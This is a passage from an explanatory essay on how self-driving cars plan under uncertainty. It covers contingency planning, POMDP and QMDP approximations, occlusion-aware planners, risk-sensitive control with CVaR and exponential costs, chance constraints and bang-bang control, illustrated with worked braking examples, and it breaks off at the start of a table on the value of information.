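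The researchers tested this in the CARLA driving simulator on left turns, right turns and overtaking, with 30 runs of each. A run counted as near-expert if the car finished as quickly as an expert would and had no near-collision. The contingency planner was near-expert in 82 of the 90 runs. A planner that chose one fixed path for the car reached its destination every time but was never near-expert, because it always waited. An overconfident planner, which chose the other driver's actions as though it controlled them, was near-expert in 30 runs and had near-collisions when the other driver didn't give way.

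The other drivers followed scripts, and the planner had learned from examples of the same manoeuvres, so real traffic would probably be harder. The left turn also works only because the other driver reacts to the car, an interaction that some planners model as a game. But the experiment isolates the benefit of planning for what the car will learn later. The fixed-path planner fell short of near-expert performance even though the researchers gave it the full set of paths the other car might take. It could not make its own later actions depend on which path the driver chose.

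### What happens if the planner expects to know everything soon

The general theory behind these methods is the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it into artificial intelligence from operations research. A POMDP consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the reward for each transition, and the probability of each observation in each state. A discount factor sets how much later rewards count. The system cannot observe the state directly, so it uses its observations to update a belief about the state. A solution is a policy that assigns an action to every possible belief to maximize the expected total reward.

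Since future observations will change the belief, a full solution automatically accounts for what each action will let the system learn, and when. For the van, the value of a slower approach would depend partly on how much sooner the hidden space comes into view relative to the last safe moment. Nobody has to choose a branching time. Exact solutions are feasible only for small problems, so engineers use approximations.

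One popular approximation, QMDP, comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It first computes Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting perfectly with full knowledge of the state. It scores each action by averaging those values over the current belief:

Q(belief, a) = Σ over states s of belief(s) × Q(s, a).

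QMDP planning is much easier because the hard part of the calculation involves no uncertainty. But as Sunberg and Kochenderfer explain in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (2020), it correctly solves a different problem, in which the uncertainty vanishes after the present step. A QMDP planner therefore never gives anything up to gain information, because it assumes that it will soon have full information whatever it does.

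The tiger problem, a standard puzzle that Sutton and Barto include in a set of lecture slides, shows how badly QMDP can fail. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a large reward. You can listen at the doors for a small penalty, and what you hear is right 85 percent of the time. A modified version adds the option of standing still, which carries no penalty and reveals nothing. QMDP assumes certainty after either action, so it treats them as equally informative and chooses to stand still. If the tiger is dangerous enough to rule out opening a door at random, QMDP will stand still forever.

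In a car, the equivalent of standing still is keeping the same speed. Suppose the software makes a decision every half second and the car is 40 m from the child's possible path, doing 11 m/s. QMDP assumes the car will know whether a child is there by its next decision, at 34.5 m, where it can still stop easily, so slowing down now seems to gain nothing. The same reasoning applies at 34.5 m, 29 m and 23.5 m. It fails only at 18 m, because half a second later the car would be 12.5 m away and would need 14.1 m to stop.

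By then the car has used up most of the distance it had for slowing down. The child can't come into view until the car is 10 m away, and to stop in time the car must have slowed to 8.8 m/s by that point. Because it starts braking at 18 m, it has to brake at 2.7 m/s², whereas 0.7 m/s² would have been enough from 40 m. A simplifying assumption has made a planner that weighs probabilities behave much like a last-moment filter.

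QMDP nevertheless works well in many driving problems. Sunberg and Kochenderfer simulated a car that had to cross three lanes of a freeway within a kilometre, among drivers whose aggressiveness it could only infer. They ran each planner 5,000 times at each of several trade-offs between safety and success. A planner that carried its uncertainty further into the future clearly beat QMDP when each driver's traits were independent, but the two performed almost equally well when observing a driver's speed revealed the other traits. The researchers point out that the car did not need any hard-to-get information to change lanes.

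*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) goes further and argues that a car needs no incentive to gather information because it will see more anyway as it moves towards its goal. QMDP was good enough in that paper's experiments. The argument is fair where the view opens up early. A car doing 11 m/s will also see the space behind the van without any special effort, but 4 m too late.

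### A planner for traffic the car can't see

Nyberg and colleagues designed their planner for hidden road users, with real collisions in mind. In February 2024, for example, a Waymo car in San Francisco struck a cyclist who had been hidden by a delivery truck. The planner considers one likely course of events, which the researchers call the "hope" course, in which visible vehicles behave as predicted and nobody emerges from the hidden area. It looks for the smoothest and fastest drive on that assumption, but accepts only plans that would also be safe if the assumption were false.

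To check this, it computes a reachable set, which contains every position a hidden road user could occupy at a given time. In the hill-crest simulation, a hidden vehicle could be anywhere out of sight and moving at any speed from zero to 20 m/s. The set shrinks as the car advances, because a stretch of road the car has just seen empty can contain only vehicles that have had time to reach it since. Planning for this shrinkage lets the car drive faster than if it assumed that the hidden area would stay as large as it is now.

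Every 0.2 seconds, the planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles for the next five seconds. It keeps a profile only if the car would avoid a collision on the hoped-for course and could also make an emergency stop from the end of each segment without entering the reachable set. If no profile meets both conditions, the car falls back on the emergency stop that the planner verified in the previous cycle, so a verified stop is always available.

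The simulation's settings explain why the safety filter had to make an emergency stop at the crest and the full planner did not. The car could brake at 5 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, so it needed 22.4 m to stop from 14 m/s. Its view ahead shrank from 50 m to 15 m as it climbed. If the car held its speed at 14 m/s, the view fell below 22.4 m after about two seconds, and the filter then intervened. To be able to stop within the final 15 m, the car had to slow to about 11.3 m/s. If it began slowing at once, it could do this by braking at only about 1 m/s², a fifth of the emergency rate.

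Unlike the plan for the junction, this one doesn't use a probability that a hidden vehicle exists. In the earlier formula, the empty road has a weight of one and the hidden vehicle has a weight of zero, but the safety constraint still covers both. The car therefore slows just as much for a crest where stopped vehicles are common as for one where nobody has ever seen any. In exchange, the safety guarantee doesn't depend on estimating a rare event correctly, though it holds only if hidden drivers obey traffic rules and the sensors detect everything in view. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that a later version could consider several futures, weighted by learned probabilities.

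### Where contingency plans fail

The most obvious limit is computing time. If a planner allowed for just two outcomes at each of 25 steps, its tree would have more than 33 million endings. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) therefore lets the tree branch only during the first few steps, then extends each branch without further splits. Other road users also multiply the branches. Ten nearby drivers with two possible actions each produce 1,024 combinations.

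Planners also have to limit the actions they try. Nyberg and colleagues' planner samples 128 continuations at each of five levels, which would give 34 billion complete profiles. To avoid this, it sorts the candidates at each level into 32 speed bands and keeps only the best-scoring one in each band, so it examines at most about 16,500 segments.

Mustafa and colleagues' planner took 175 milliseconds per plan on average, during which a car at 11 m/s travels 1.9 m. They wrote it in Python, and it would run faster if it evaluated candidates in parallel. Zheng and colleagues report that specialized methods can plan around occlusions in dense traffic in tens of milliseconds, both in simulation and on real vehicles. Even so, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* that predictive controllers ensure safety only over the period they predict, so engineers must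 accept longer delays to plan further ahead.

A more serious problem is that the tree may omit an outcome. At the junction, the oncoming driver might begin to turn, lose confidence and stop across the car's lane. Neither branch includes this, so the safety constraint doesn't cover it. Pruning a large tree to save time can also remove the branch that turns out to matter. Nyberg and colleagues cover every movement within set limits of speed and acceleration instead of relying on a list of outcomes, but the car then has to slow for all of those movements.

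The tree may also include the outcome that occurs but give it the wrong probability. In *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*, Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi (2022) prepare for the case where the car changes its estimate of another driver at the last second. They train a second driving policy to complete the same left turn in a different way. Half of its training runs start from situations the main policy got into, so that it learns to take over partway through.

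Finally, the planner's estimate of the branching time may be wrong. In the junction example with a 10 percent chance of a turn, suppose the other driver's intention becomes clear after 2.5 seconds instead of two, and the car holds its speed for the extra half second. It then has only 4.2 m left and reaches the crossing point at 6.2 m/s, even with full braking. An estimate that is too late is safer but wastes time, and in the extreme case the contingency planner becomes the worst-case planner.

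Replanning at every step reduces the effect of the error, since the car can delay the branching time if other drivers' intentions are still unclear. Zheng and colleagues also describe ways to estimate the branching time as the car drives. Some planners branch once the predicted movements are different enough to tell apart, while others calculate the latest moment at which every continuation is still safe. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) drops the assumption that all intentions become clear at once, so a plan can branch when one driver's intention is known and again when another's is.

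Mustafa and colleagues' results suggest that the estimate of the branching time need not be exact, as long as it isn't too short. Their planner used a fixed time of 2.4 seconds and covered 91.3 m on average at the T-junction. A version given the true branching time covered 91.7 m. But when they set the time to 2.0 seconds or less, the planner could not always find a plan that kept the risk below their limit, where they define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. In those cases, it used the least risky plan it could find.

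## The case for giving rare disasters extra weight: risk-sensitive control

The contingency planner at the junction weighted each branch by its probability, and only its safety constraint kept it from neglecting the unlikely ones. Risk-sensitive control instead gives an unlikely disaster more weight than its probability alone would justify. The standard theory of control starts from the opposite extreme, a problem in which uncertainty does not affect the best action.

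### When uncertainty makes no difference

Suppose a car needs to brake at an unknown rate x, and the penalty for braking at u is the squared error (x − u)². If the car's probability distribution for x has mean m and variance s², the expected penalty is (m − u)² + s². The choice of u doesn't affect s², so the car should brake at m, however uncertain it is. A car that is certain it needs 0.5 m/s² therefore brakes exactly as hard as one that assigns a 10 percent chance to needing 5 m/s² and a 90 percent chance to needing no braking.

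This property is called certainty equivalence. The Bank of England paper *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* traces it to the economists Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1958). It also holds for long sequences of decisions in the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory. The next state is Ax + Bu + w, where x is the current state, u the action and w a random disturbance, and each step adds a penalty of Qx² + Ru². The best action is −Kx, where the gain K sets how strongly the controller corrects a deviation. Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, points out that K doesn't depend on how large the disturbances are. A controller that can't observe x directly applies the same gain to its best estimate of x.

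*Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) explains why. When future costs are quadratic, the disturbance adds only terms that average to zero and one term that the action can't change. This result requires linear dynamics, quadratic costs, no limits on states or actions, and disturbances that don't depend on what the controller does. The controller must also know A and B, though errors in them do fairly little harm. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) shows that the loss from treating a fitted model as the truth grows only with about the square of the model's error, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

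The other assumptions don't hold in the case of the double-parked van. Braking force is limited, the harm from a collision doesn't follow a smooth quadratic curve, and the car's speed affects how much time it has left when the child comes into view.

### Exponential cost

In 1973, David Jacobson proposed replacing the expected cost with

(1/θ) × log E[exp(θC)],

where C is the total cost and E the expected value. When θ is positive, the exponential makes large costs count disproportionately. When it is negative, the controller becomes risk-seeking, and as θ approaches zero the formula turns back into the ordinary expected cost. For small θ it is approximately

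E[C] + (θ/2) × Var(C),

so θ is roughly a price on variance. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) notes that the full criterion also includes higher moments, and for rare disasters these matter. Take a hazard with a probability of 0.5 percent and a cost of 100. Its mean cost is 0.5 and its variance 49.75. At θ = 0.0127 the approximation gives 0.82, while the exact value is 1.00.

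In the linear-quadratic problem, a positive θ raises the gain. Let Px² be the cost of starting the next step in state x, and W the variance of the disturbance. With a single state variable, the recursion that Jang gives replaces P with

P/(1 − 2θPW),

and the gain is then AB times this number, divided by R plus B² times this number. Set A, B, R, P and W all to 1, and suppose a car has drifted a metre from the centre of its lane. With θ = 0, the controller corrects half the drift in the next step. With θ = 0.25 it corrects two thirds, and with θ = 0.4 five sixths. The noise now matters as well. If W falls to 0.5, the controller with θ = 0.25 corrects only 57 percent.

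The correction is still proportional to the drift, so the action is still graded, but with a steeper slope. A car already in the centre of its lane makes no correction at any value of θ.

At θ = 0.5 the denominator reaches zero and the method breaks down. The probability of a large disturbance w falls as exp(−w²/2W), while its exponential cost grows as exp(θPw²). Once θP reaches 1/(2W), the cost grows at least as fast as the probability falls, so every action has an infinite expected cost and the controller has no basis for choosing among them.

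Peter Whittle extended the theory to controllers that can't observe the state directly, and *iRiSC* (2021) summarizes his proof. The controller can still act on a single estimate of the state, but if θ is positive, the estimate is pessimistic. The controller chooses it by weighing how bad a state would be against how improbable it is.

### Brainard and the smaller dose

Uncertainty can also weaken the best response. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a policymaker who doesn't know how strongly a policy will work. Suppose the aim is to remove a deviation e, and an action u removes ku of it, where k has mean k̄ and variance V. The expected squared deviation that remains is

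(e − k̄u)² + Vu²,

and the best action is u = k̄e/(k̄² + V). If k averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the policymaker should take 80 percent of the step that would be right under certainty. Certainty equivalence fails here because the uncertainty multiplies the action, so a larger step creates more variance. The Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve, comparing the idea to starting with "a somewhat smaller dose" of a medicine of unknown strength.

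The result has many exceptions. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, note that Brainard's own paper includes cases that call for a stronger response. Economists who plan for the worst case, instead of averaging over possibilities, also usually recommend stronger action. Dupraz and colleagues also argue that if the public expects a central bank to hold back, inflation expectations move away from the target, and the bank may end up acting just as strongly with a worse result.

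How a car should respond to uncertainty depends heavily on the squared cost, which penalizes doing too much as heavily as doing too little. That is reasonable for a steering correction on a road that may be icy, where smaller movements make sense. But when the car is braking for a child, slowing too much loses a second or two, while slowing too little may kill the child, so doubt about the brakes is a reason to start braking earlier.

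### The worst one percent

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over a given worst fraction of outcomes. The earlier hazard has a probability of 0.5 percent and a cost of 100. If slowing costs 1 and removes the hazard completely, a car that minimizes expected cost carries on, because the expected cost of carrying on is only 0.5.

If the car carries on, half of the worst 1 percent of outcomes are collisions that cost 100 and the other half cost nothing, so their average cost is 50. If the car slows, every outcome costs 1. A car that minimizes the average cost of the worst 1 percent, the CVaR, therefore slows.

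CVaR over the worst 1 percent in effect multiplies the hazard's probability by 100, up to a maximum of 1. The expected-cost car slows when the probability of a collision exceeds one in a hundred, and the CVaR car slows when it exceeds one in ten thousand. This is a special case of a theorem that Majumdar and Pavone borrow from finance in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017). By that theorem, CVaR and related risk measures each equal the expected cost under the worst probabilities in some permitted set. They therefore provide some protection against underestimated hazards as well as giving disasters extra weight.

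### Capping the probability of harm

A chance constraint limits the probability of harm. Mustafa and colleagues write it as P(distance ≤ r) ≤ 1 − δ, where r is the safety distance and δ is the required confidence. The planner optimizes its other objectives within this limit.

If a planner's uncertainty about position follows a normal distribution, the cap is easy to apply because it becomes an extra margin of distance proportional to the standard deviation. But *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) criticizes the classical version as very conservative because it divides the permitted risk equally among all obstacles, including distant ones. With a cap of 1 percent and ten obstacles, each gets 0.1 percent, even if nine are too far away to hit.

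A cap also brings back a threshold. If the cap is 1 percent, the car need not respond to a hazard with a probability of 0.9 percent, whether it would dent a bumper or kill someone. If the estimate rises to 1.1 percent, the car's response may be gradual or abrupt, depending on how much partial slowing reduces the probability of a collision. If slowing by a tenth always cut that probability by a tenth, the car would have to slow by only about 9 percent to get back under the cap, and it would slow further as the estimate rose. But if the hazard is a child who might step out 10 m ahead, the car will hit the child at any speed above 8.8 m/s, so slowing from 11 to 9 m/s doesn't reduce the probability of a collision at all. When the estimate crosses the cap, the permitted speed therefore drops from 11 to 8.8 m/s at once. If the estimate hovers around 1 percent, the car may repeatedly brake and speed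 up again.

Sometimes no action satisfies the cap. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) warns that requiring zero risk at every step can leave a safety filter with no permitted action. Its filter can therefore exceed the cap slightly, but with a penalty. This makes the cap more like a penalty term than a strict constraint, though the filter still has a second, higher limit that it cannot exceed.

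### Which risk measure should a robot use?

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a government agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the harm the robot might do. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk, and they propose six axioms that it should satisfy:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit is at least as large |
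| Translation invariance | Adding a certain cost of c raises the deposit by exactly c |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than their two separate deposits |
| Comonotone additivity | If two robots' costs rise and fall together, they need exactly the sum |
| Law invariance | Costs with the same probabilities require the same deposit |

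The only measures that satisfy all six axioms are expected cost, the worst case, CVaR, and weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. Majumdar and Pavone find the two extremes, expected cost and the worst case, unsatisfactory in practice. Few passengers would accept a car just because it avoids crashes on average, and a car that had to rule out every possible crash could never drive.

They show how measures that break the axioms can go wrong. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75 and the second's is 3.44, so a robot that minimizes this sum picks the second. Chance constraints have a different weakness. They correspond to value at risk, the cost that outcomes exceed with no more than a given probability, which doesn't reflect how large the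 costs beyond that point are. A robot that minimizes value at risk at a level of 30 percent would choose a controller with a 20 percent chance of costing ten billion over one that never costs more than 3, because the first has slightly lower costs in the middle of the range.

The exponential criterion violates positive homogeneity, subadditivity and comonotone additivity. Majumdar and Pavone concede that the two axioms about combining costs may not suit low-level tasks, such as keeping a humanoid robot's torso upright while it looks at a target. They think positive homogeneity applies almost everywhere, since doubling every cost could just mean changing the currency. But θ is measured per unit of cost, so an engineer who changes the currency can rescale θ to match. If the stakes really double, a robot that becomes more than twice as averse to them isn't obviously irrational.

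### Arbitrary levels, broken plans and thin tails

The axioms do not determine the level of CVaR. In the example above, the car slows at a probability of one in 10,000 if it considers the worst 1 percent of outcomes, one in 2,000 for the worst 5 percent and one in 500 for the worst 20 percent. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the level from people's choices. *DiffCVaR* (2026) reports that planners with a fixed level become too conservative in dense traffic, and that hand-written rules for adjusting the level are hard to tune.

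CVaR can also make a car abandon its own plan. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a parked van around the next corner and, if there is one, a 0.5 percent chance of a child behind it. Hitting the child costs 100, and slowing down costs 1. Before the corner, the car considers the worst 1 percent of all outcomes. Those outcomes cost 0.5 on average if it plans to drive past any van at full speed, and 1 if it plans to slow for one, so it plans not to slow. When it turns the corner and sees a van, the worst 1 percent of the remaining outcomes cost 50 on average if it keeps its speed, so it slows. Seeing the van gave it no reason to change the plan, which already allowed for one.

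Majumdar and Pavone propose applying the risk measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end. This makes plans consistent, but the result is harder to interpret because it contains worst cases of worst cases. The exponential criterion avoids this problem because averaging exponentials in two stages gives the same answer as averaging them all at once.

The most serious difficulty is that rare events leave little data. If a car has passed 300 vans without a child running out, we can be about 95 percent confident that the probability is below one in a hundred, the threshold for minimizing expected cost. We would need about 30,000 such passes to be equally confident that it is below one in ten thousand, the threshold for CVaR over the worst 1 percent. A criterion that gives more weight to rare disasters therefore relies more on probabilities that nobody has measured well.

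Checking an estimate of CVaR is also hard. Ziegel (2013) proved in *Coherence and elicitability* that no scoring rule can reliably rank competing CVaR estimates against historical data. Bamberg and Neuhierl show in *On the non-existence of conditional value-at-risk* that the average that defines CVaR can be infinite for financial positions where extreme losses are common enough.

### Results from driving and robots

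In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to cross junctions without traffic lights. Their method maximizes the average return over the worst quarter of outcomes and adds a barrier-function filter whose strictness varies with the system's uncertainty. They counted collisions and traffic offences as violations.

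| Version | Violations | Runs that stalled | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning method, several networks | 15.2% | 5.9% | 7.9 m/s |
| CVaR, no filter | 10.1% | 0.1% | 7.8 m/s |
| Filter with fixed strictness | 4.6% | 86.2% | 3.8 m/s |
| CVaR with adaptive filter | 4.5% | 3.2% | 7.3 m/s |

The CVaR version without a filter had a third fewer violations than the standard method at almost the same speed. Li and colleagues varied the fraction of outcomes that CVaR covers. At the most cautious setting, the car treated normal traffic as dangerous and froze, while ignoring the tail led to more violations.

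Risk-sensitive control helps less when the rest of the system is already good. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) scores 64 candidate paths by their predicted long-term results, with a penalty based on the worst 20 percent. On a benchmark built from recorded driving, its score for avoiding at-fault collisions was 99.5 out of 100, compared with 98.9 for the planner it builds on, while its progress score fell from 89.1 to 88.7. Most of the improvement came from better prediction. Adding the risk-sensitive ranking last raised the collision score only from 99.3 to 99.5.

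*RCSP* (2026) tested a simulated wheeled robot among moving obstacles, with 60 runs per method. With the same safety filter, the robot had no collisions under CVaR scoring and one under average scoring. Without the filter, the CVaR planner collided in 47 percent of runs and ran out of time in another 35 percent. CVaR may have helped a little, but it clearly could not replace the filter.

A test on a real robot gives a better idea of the drawbacks of too much caution. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained policies for a four-legged robot at different levels of risk aversion and ran 15 trials of each policy on each surface.

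| Policy | Time on flat ground | Success on a ramp | Success on rough turf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected return | 12 s | 30% | 55% |
| CVaR, worst 25 percent | 15 s | 70% | 60% |
| CVaR, worst 5 percent | 18 s | 55% | 85% |

On the ramp, the most cautious policy took such short steps that it failed to climb in 30 percent of trials. No level of caution was best everywhere, so Zeng and Dixit had the robot try several and keep the one that earned the most reward. This took about two minutes on flat ground and on the ramp. A car can't choose its level of caution by trial and error when an error could mean hitting a child.

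These experiments mostly test mild risk aversion. An average over the worst fifth or quarter of outcomes includes many ordinary bad results, such as near misses and long waits. *RiSE-Drive* represents each path's possible results with ten quantiles. If these are evenly spaced, a disaster with a 0.5 percent probability falls beyond the last one and may not affect the score.

### Graded, or only earlier?

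Suppose the car can slow partially. Slowing by a fraction s costs s and reduces the cost of a collision from 100 to 100(1 − s). Under translation invariance and positive homogeneity, the risk is then

s + (1 − s) × (risk of carrying on).

This is a straight line in s, so the best choice is nearly always at one end. If the risk of carrying on is below 1, the car shouldn't slow at all, and if it is above 1, the car should slow fully. Every measure that satisfies Majumdar and Pavone's axioms gives an all-or-nothing answer here, and greater risk aversion only lowers the threshold. The exponential criterion can give a graded answer because it breaks positive homogeneity:

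| Probability of the hazard | Expected cost | CVaR, worst 1 percent | Exponential, θ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | no slowing | no slowing | no slowing |
| 0.1% | no slowing | full | no slowing |
| 0.2% | no slowing | full | 19% |
| 0.5% | no slowing | full | 65% |
| 0.8% | no slowing | full | 89% |
| 2% | full | full | full |

Financial research has found the same pattern. Brandtner (2013) showed in *Conditional Value-at-Risk, spectral risk measures and (non-)diversification in portfolio selection problems* that investors who use CVaR and related measures tend towards extreme portfolios, and never find it optimal to diversify if a risk-free asset is available. Li and Xu (2013) note in *Optimal Dynamic Portfolio with Mean-CVaR Criterion* that minimizing CVaR alone has a binary solution. *Belief-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion* (2025) describes similar behavior in a simulated boat that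 decides when to switch on its sensors. When the researchers made it focus on the worst 1 percent of outcomes instead of the worst 10 percent, it switched sensors on sooner and off later. Breaches of its risk limit fell from 1.6 to 0.4 percent, but its sensors used more energy.

CVaR does produce graded action when the uncertainty varies smoothly. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) shows that, for a normal distribution, CVaR equals the mean adjusted by a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. For the worst 5 percent, that multiple is about 2.06. Suppose a car measures the distance to a pedestrian as 12 m. With a perfect sensor, the highest speed from which it could stop in time is 9.9 m/s. If the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the average distance in the worst 5 percent of cases is 11 m, and the speed limit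 falls to 9.4 m/s. With a standard deviation of 1 m, the limit falls to 8.8 m/s.

Risk aversion therefore makes action graded only if the criterion is curved, like the exponential one, or the danger varies continuously, like the distance to a pedestrian in view. For a hazard that is either there or not, like the child behind the van, CVaR mainly makes the car act at a lower probability of the hazard being there. Any gradual slowing then has to come from the penalties, as it did at the junction, where braking twice as hard carried four times the penalty.

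## The case against half-measures: find out, then commit

Anna Salamon objects to half speed because people often arrive at it by averaging two plans. A comment below *The correct response to uncertainty is not half-speed* gives the arithmetic for her drive to the hotel. Someone who is 75 percent sure that the hotel is ahead and 25 percent sure that it is behind might take the weighted average of 60 mph forwards and 60 mph backwards and get 30 mph forwards, which isn't the best choice in either case.

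Salamon advises thinking briefly about which plan is better, then carrying it out properly. She once half-wrote a document while worrying about whether to give the job to someone else. She could instead have written it at full speed, handed it over, or worked on it at full speed for a fixed period and then stopped to evaluate. The last option limits how long she would spend on the wrong plan.

On the road, this means driving some distance at 60 mph and turning back if there is no hotel. Her commenters worked out how far to go before turning back if the driver doesn't know the hotel's direction or distance. The driver goes a mile one way, returns and goes two miles the other way, then four miles the first way, and keeps doubling. Unless the hotel is very close to the start, the search is at most about nine times as long as the direct route. The same search takes twice as long at 30 mph, so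 uncertainty gives the driver no reason to slow down, though it does affect where to turn round.

Another commenter says this holds when there are two possible worlds, each with its own best choice, and the best choice is always one of those two, whatever the probability of each world. Many problems don't have this structure. Several readers said they would slow down to look for landmarks. Later readers added that half speed is reasonable when speed itself is the danger, as when a car passes a van.

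Slowing down can also help when an answer is on its way. Suppose the hotel is either 15 miles ahead or 5 miles behind, with equal probability, and a friend will call in ten minutes to say which. At 60 mph, the driver will be either 5 or 15 miles from the hotel when the friend calls. At 30 mph, the driver will be 10 miles away in both cases. The average distance is the same at either speed, but slowing down reduces the worst case from 15 miles to 10.

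Salamon accepts that people should often hedge. She objects to compromising without first picturing both outcomes and looking for an action that would turn out well in either. The contingency planner at the junction looked for such an action, so Salamon and the engineers who favour slowing early disagree less than her title suggests.

### When a partial response is best

Let x be how much the car slows, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Let c be the cost of slowing completely, p the probability of the hazard, and L the loss if the car meets it at full speed. If the harm falls in proportion to the slowing, the expected cost is

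cx + pL(1 − x).

As in the CVaR example, this is a straight line in x, so the car should slow either completely or not at all. The better choice switches at p = c/L.

If the harm instead falls with the square of the remaining speed, the expected cost is

cx + pL(1 − x)².

Now the first bit of slowing saves twice as much as before and the last bit saves almost nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best response, x = 1 − c/(2pL), once p exceeds c/(2L). Below that, the car shouldn't slow. With a loss 100 times the cost of slowing completely, the two rules give:

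| Probability of the hazard | Harm falls in proportion | Harm falls with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6% | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.9 |

Under the square rule, slowing by half at 1 percent has an expected loss of 0.75c, compared with c for either extreme. At 5 percent, the best response has an expected loss of 0.95c, only slightly better than slowing fully. A graded response is therefore most useful when the evidence is close to the point where a binary system would switch.

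The square rule is a reasonable first approximation for collisions because impact energy grows with the square of impact speed, but braking changes how that energy depends on the car's approach speed. For the child who appears 10 m ahead, approaching at 10 m/s instead of 11 removes 48 percent of the impact energy, and approaching at 9 m/s removes 93 percent. At 8.8 m/s the car stops in time, so slowing further has no added benefit. Each reduction of 1 m/s also adds more travel time than the last. Over the 40 m approach, the first adds 0.36 seconds and the second adds 0.44.

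To combine these, suppose the harm of a collision at the original speed equals some number of seconds of delay, and that harm falls with impact energy. If the harm at the original speed, multiplied by the probability of a child, is below about 0.66 seconds, the car should stay at 11 m/s. If it is above about 1.2 seconds, the car should slow to 8.8 m/s. In between, the best speed falls smoothly. The response is graded, but it goes from nothing to its maximum before the probability doubles. The range would be wider if the child might appear at various distances, since slowing below 8.8 m/s would then prevent some collisions too.

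### When the middle is worst

Suppose a car needs to merge into a lane where a truck is level with it. Over five seconds, accelerating at 2 m/s² would put the car 25 m ahead of the truck, and braking at 2 m/s² would put it 25 m behind. A planner that averaged the two would hold its speed and stay beside the truck. A car that starts the merge and then stops halfway across the line blocks both lanes.

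We can represent this by adding 4Mx(1 − x) to the first formula, where x is now the fraction of the manoeuvre completed and M is the extra harm from stopping halfway. The added term is zero at both ends and positive between them, so the best choice is always either to complete the manoeuvre or not to start it, and changing p affects only which of the two is better.

Salamon gives an example from parkour, the sport of running and jumping over obstacles. Novices can't safely attempt certain jumps because they may lose their nerve after it is too late to stop. Half-attempting the jump is apparently more dangerous than either jumping or staying put. Doubts should therefore be settled before take-off, and the same is true of a merge.

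### Bang-bang control

Control engineers call a controller bang-bang if it switches only between its extreme settings, like a thermostat that turns a boiler fully on or off. For some tasks, this is provably the best method. If a car can accelerate and brake at up to 7 m/s², the quickest way to move it 28 m, starting and ending at rest, is to accelerate fully for the first half and brake fully for the second. This takes 4.0 seconds. Accelerating and braking half as hard takes 5.7 seconds.

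Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, show how the best action depends on what the controller pays for acting. Let the action a range from −1 to 1, and let its effect on the system's motion be proportional to a. By a result called Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best action at each moment maximizes

qa − cost(a),

where q measures how much a small push would improve everything that follows. If acting is free, this is a straight line in a, so the maximum is at one end. If the cost is the size of the action, |a|, the controller does nothing until q exceeds 1 and then acts fully. If the cost is a², the best action is q/2, up to the limit.

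| Value of a push, q | No cost | Cost \|a\| | Cost a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The contingency planner at the junction braked gradually because its objective penalized the square of its braking. A planner whose objective penalizes only lost time and collisions has no reason to brake gently. If it can detect the hazard clearly, its best plan is to keep its speed until the last safe moment and then brake fully.

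Seyde and colleagues also found that learning systems tend to settle on extreme actions without being told to. They trained simulated robots to walk, run and balance poles using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Many of the robots ended up using mostly the extremes, although they could choose any action in the range. Robots restricted to the extremes generally did about as well. Penalizing large or abrupt actions made the robots' movements smoother but sometimes hurt their performance. On tasks with rare rewards, a penalty could stop a robot from moving enough to find any reward at all. These experiments were all in simulation, so they didn't account for wear on the machine or the effects on a passenger.

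### What an answer is worth before and after the deadline

The "find out" part of Salamon's advice depends on the value of information. Suppose again that slowing completely costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100, and that no partial response is available. A car that must choose now pays 1 or 100p in expectation, whichever is smaller. If it first receives a perfect signal, and can still act on it, it pays 1 only when the hazard is real, which averages p. The value of the signal is therefore

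min(1, 100p) − p.

| Probability of the hazard | Choose now | Wait, signal arrives in time | Wait, signal arrives too late | Value of a timely signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
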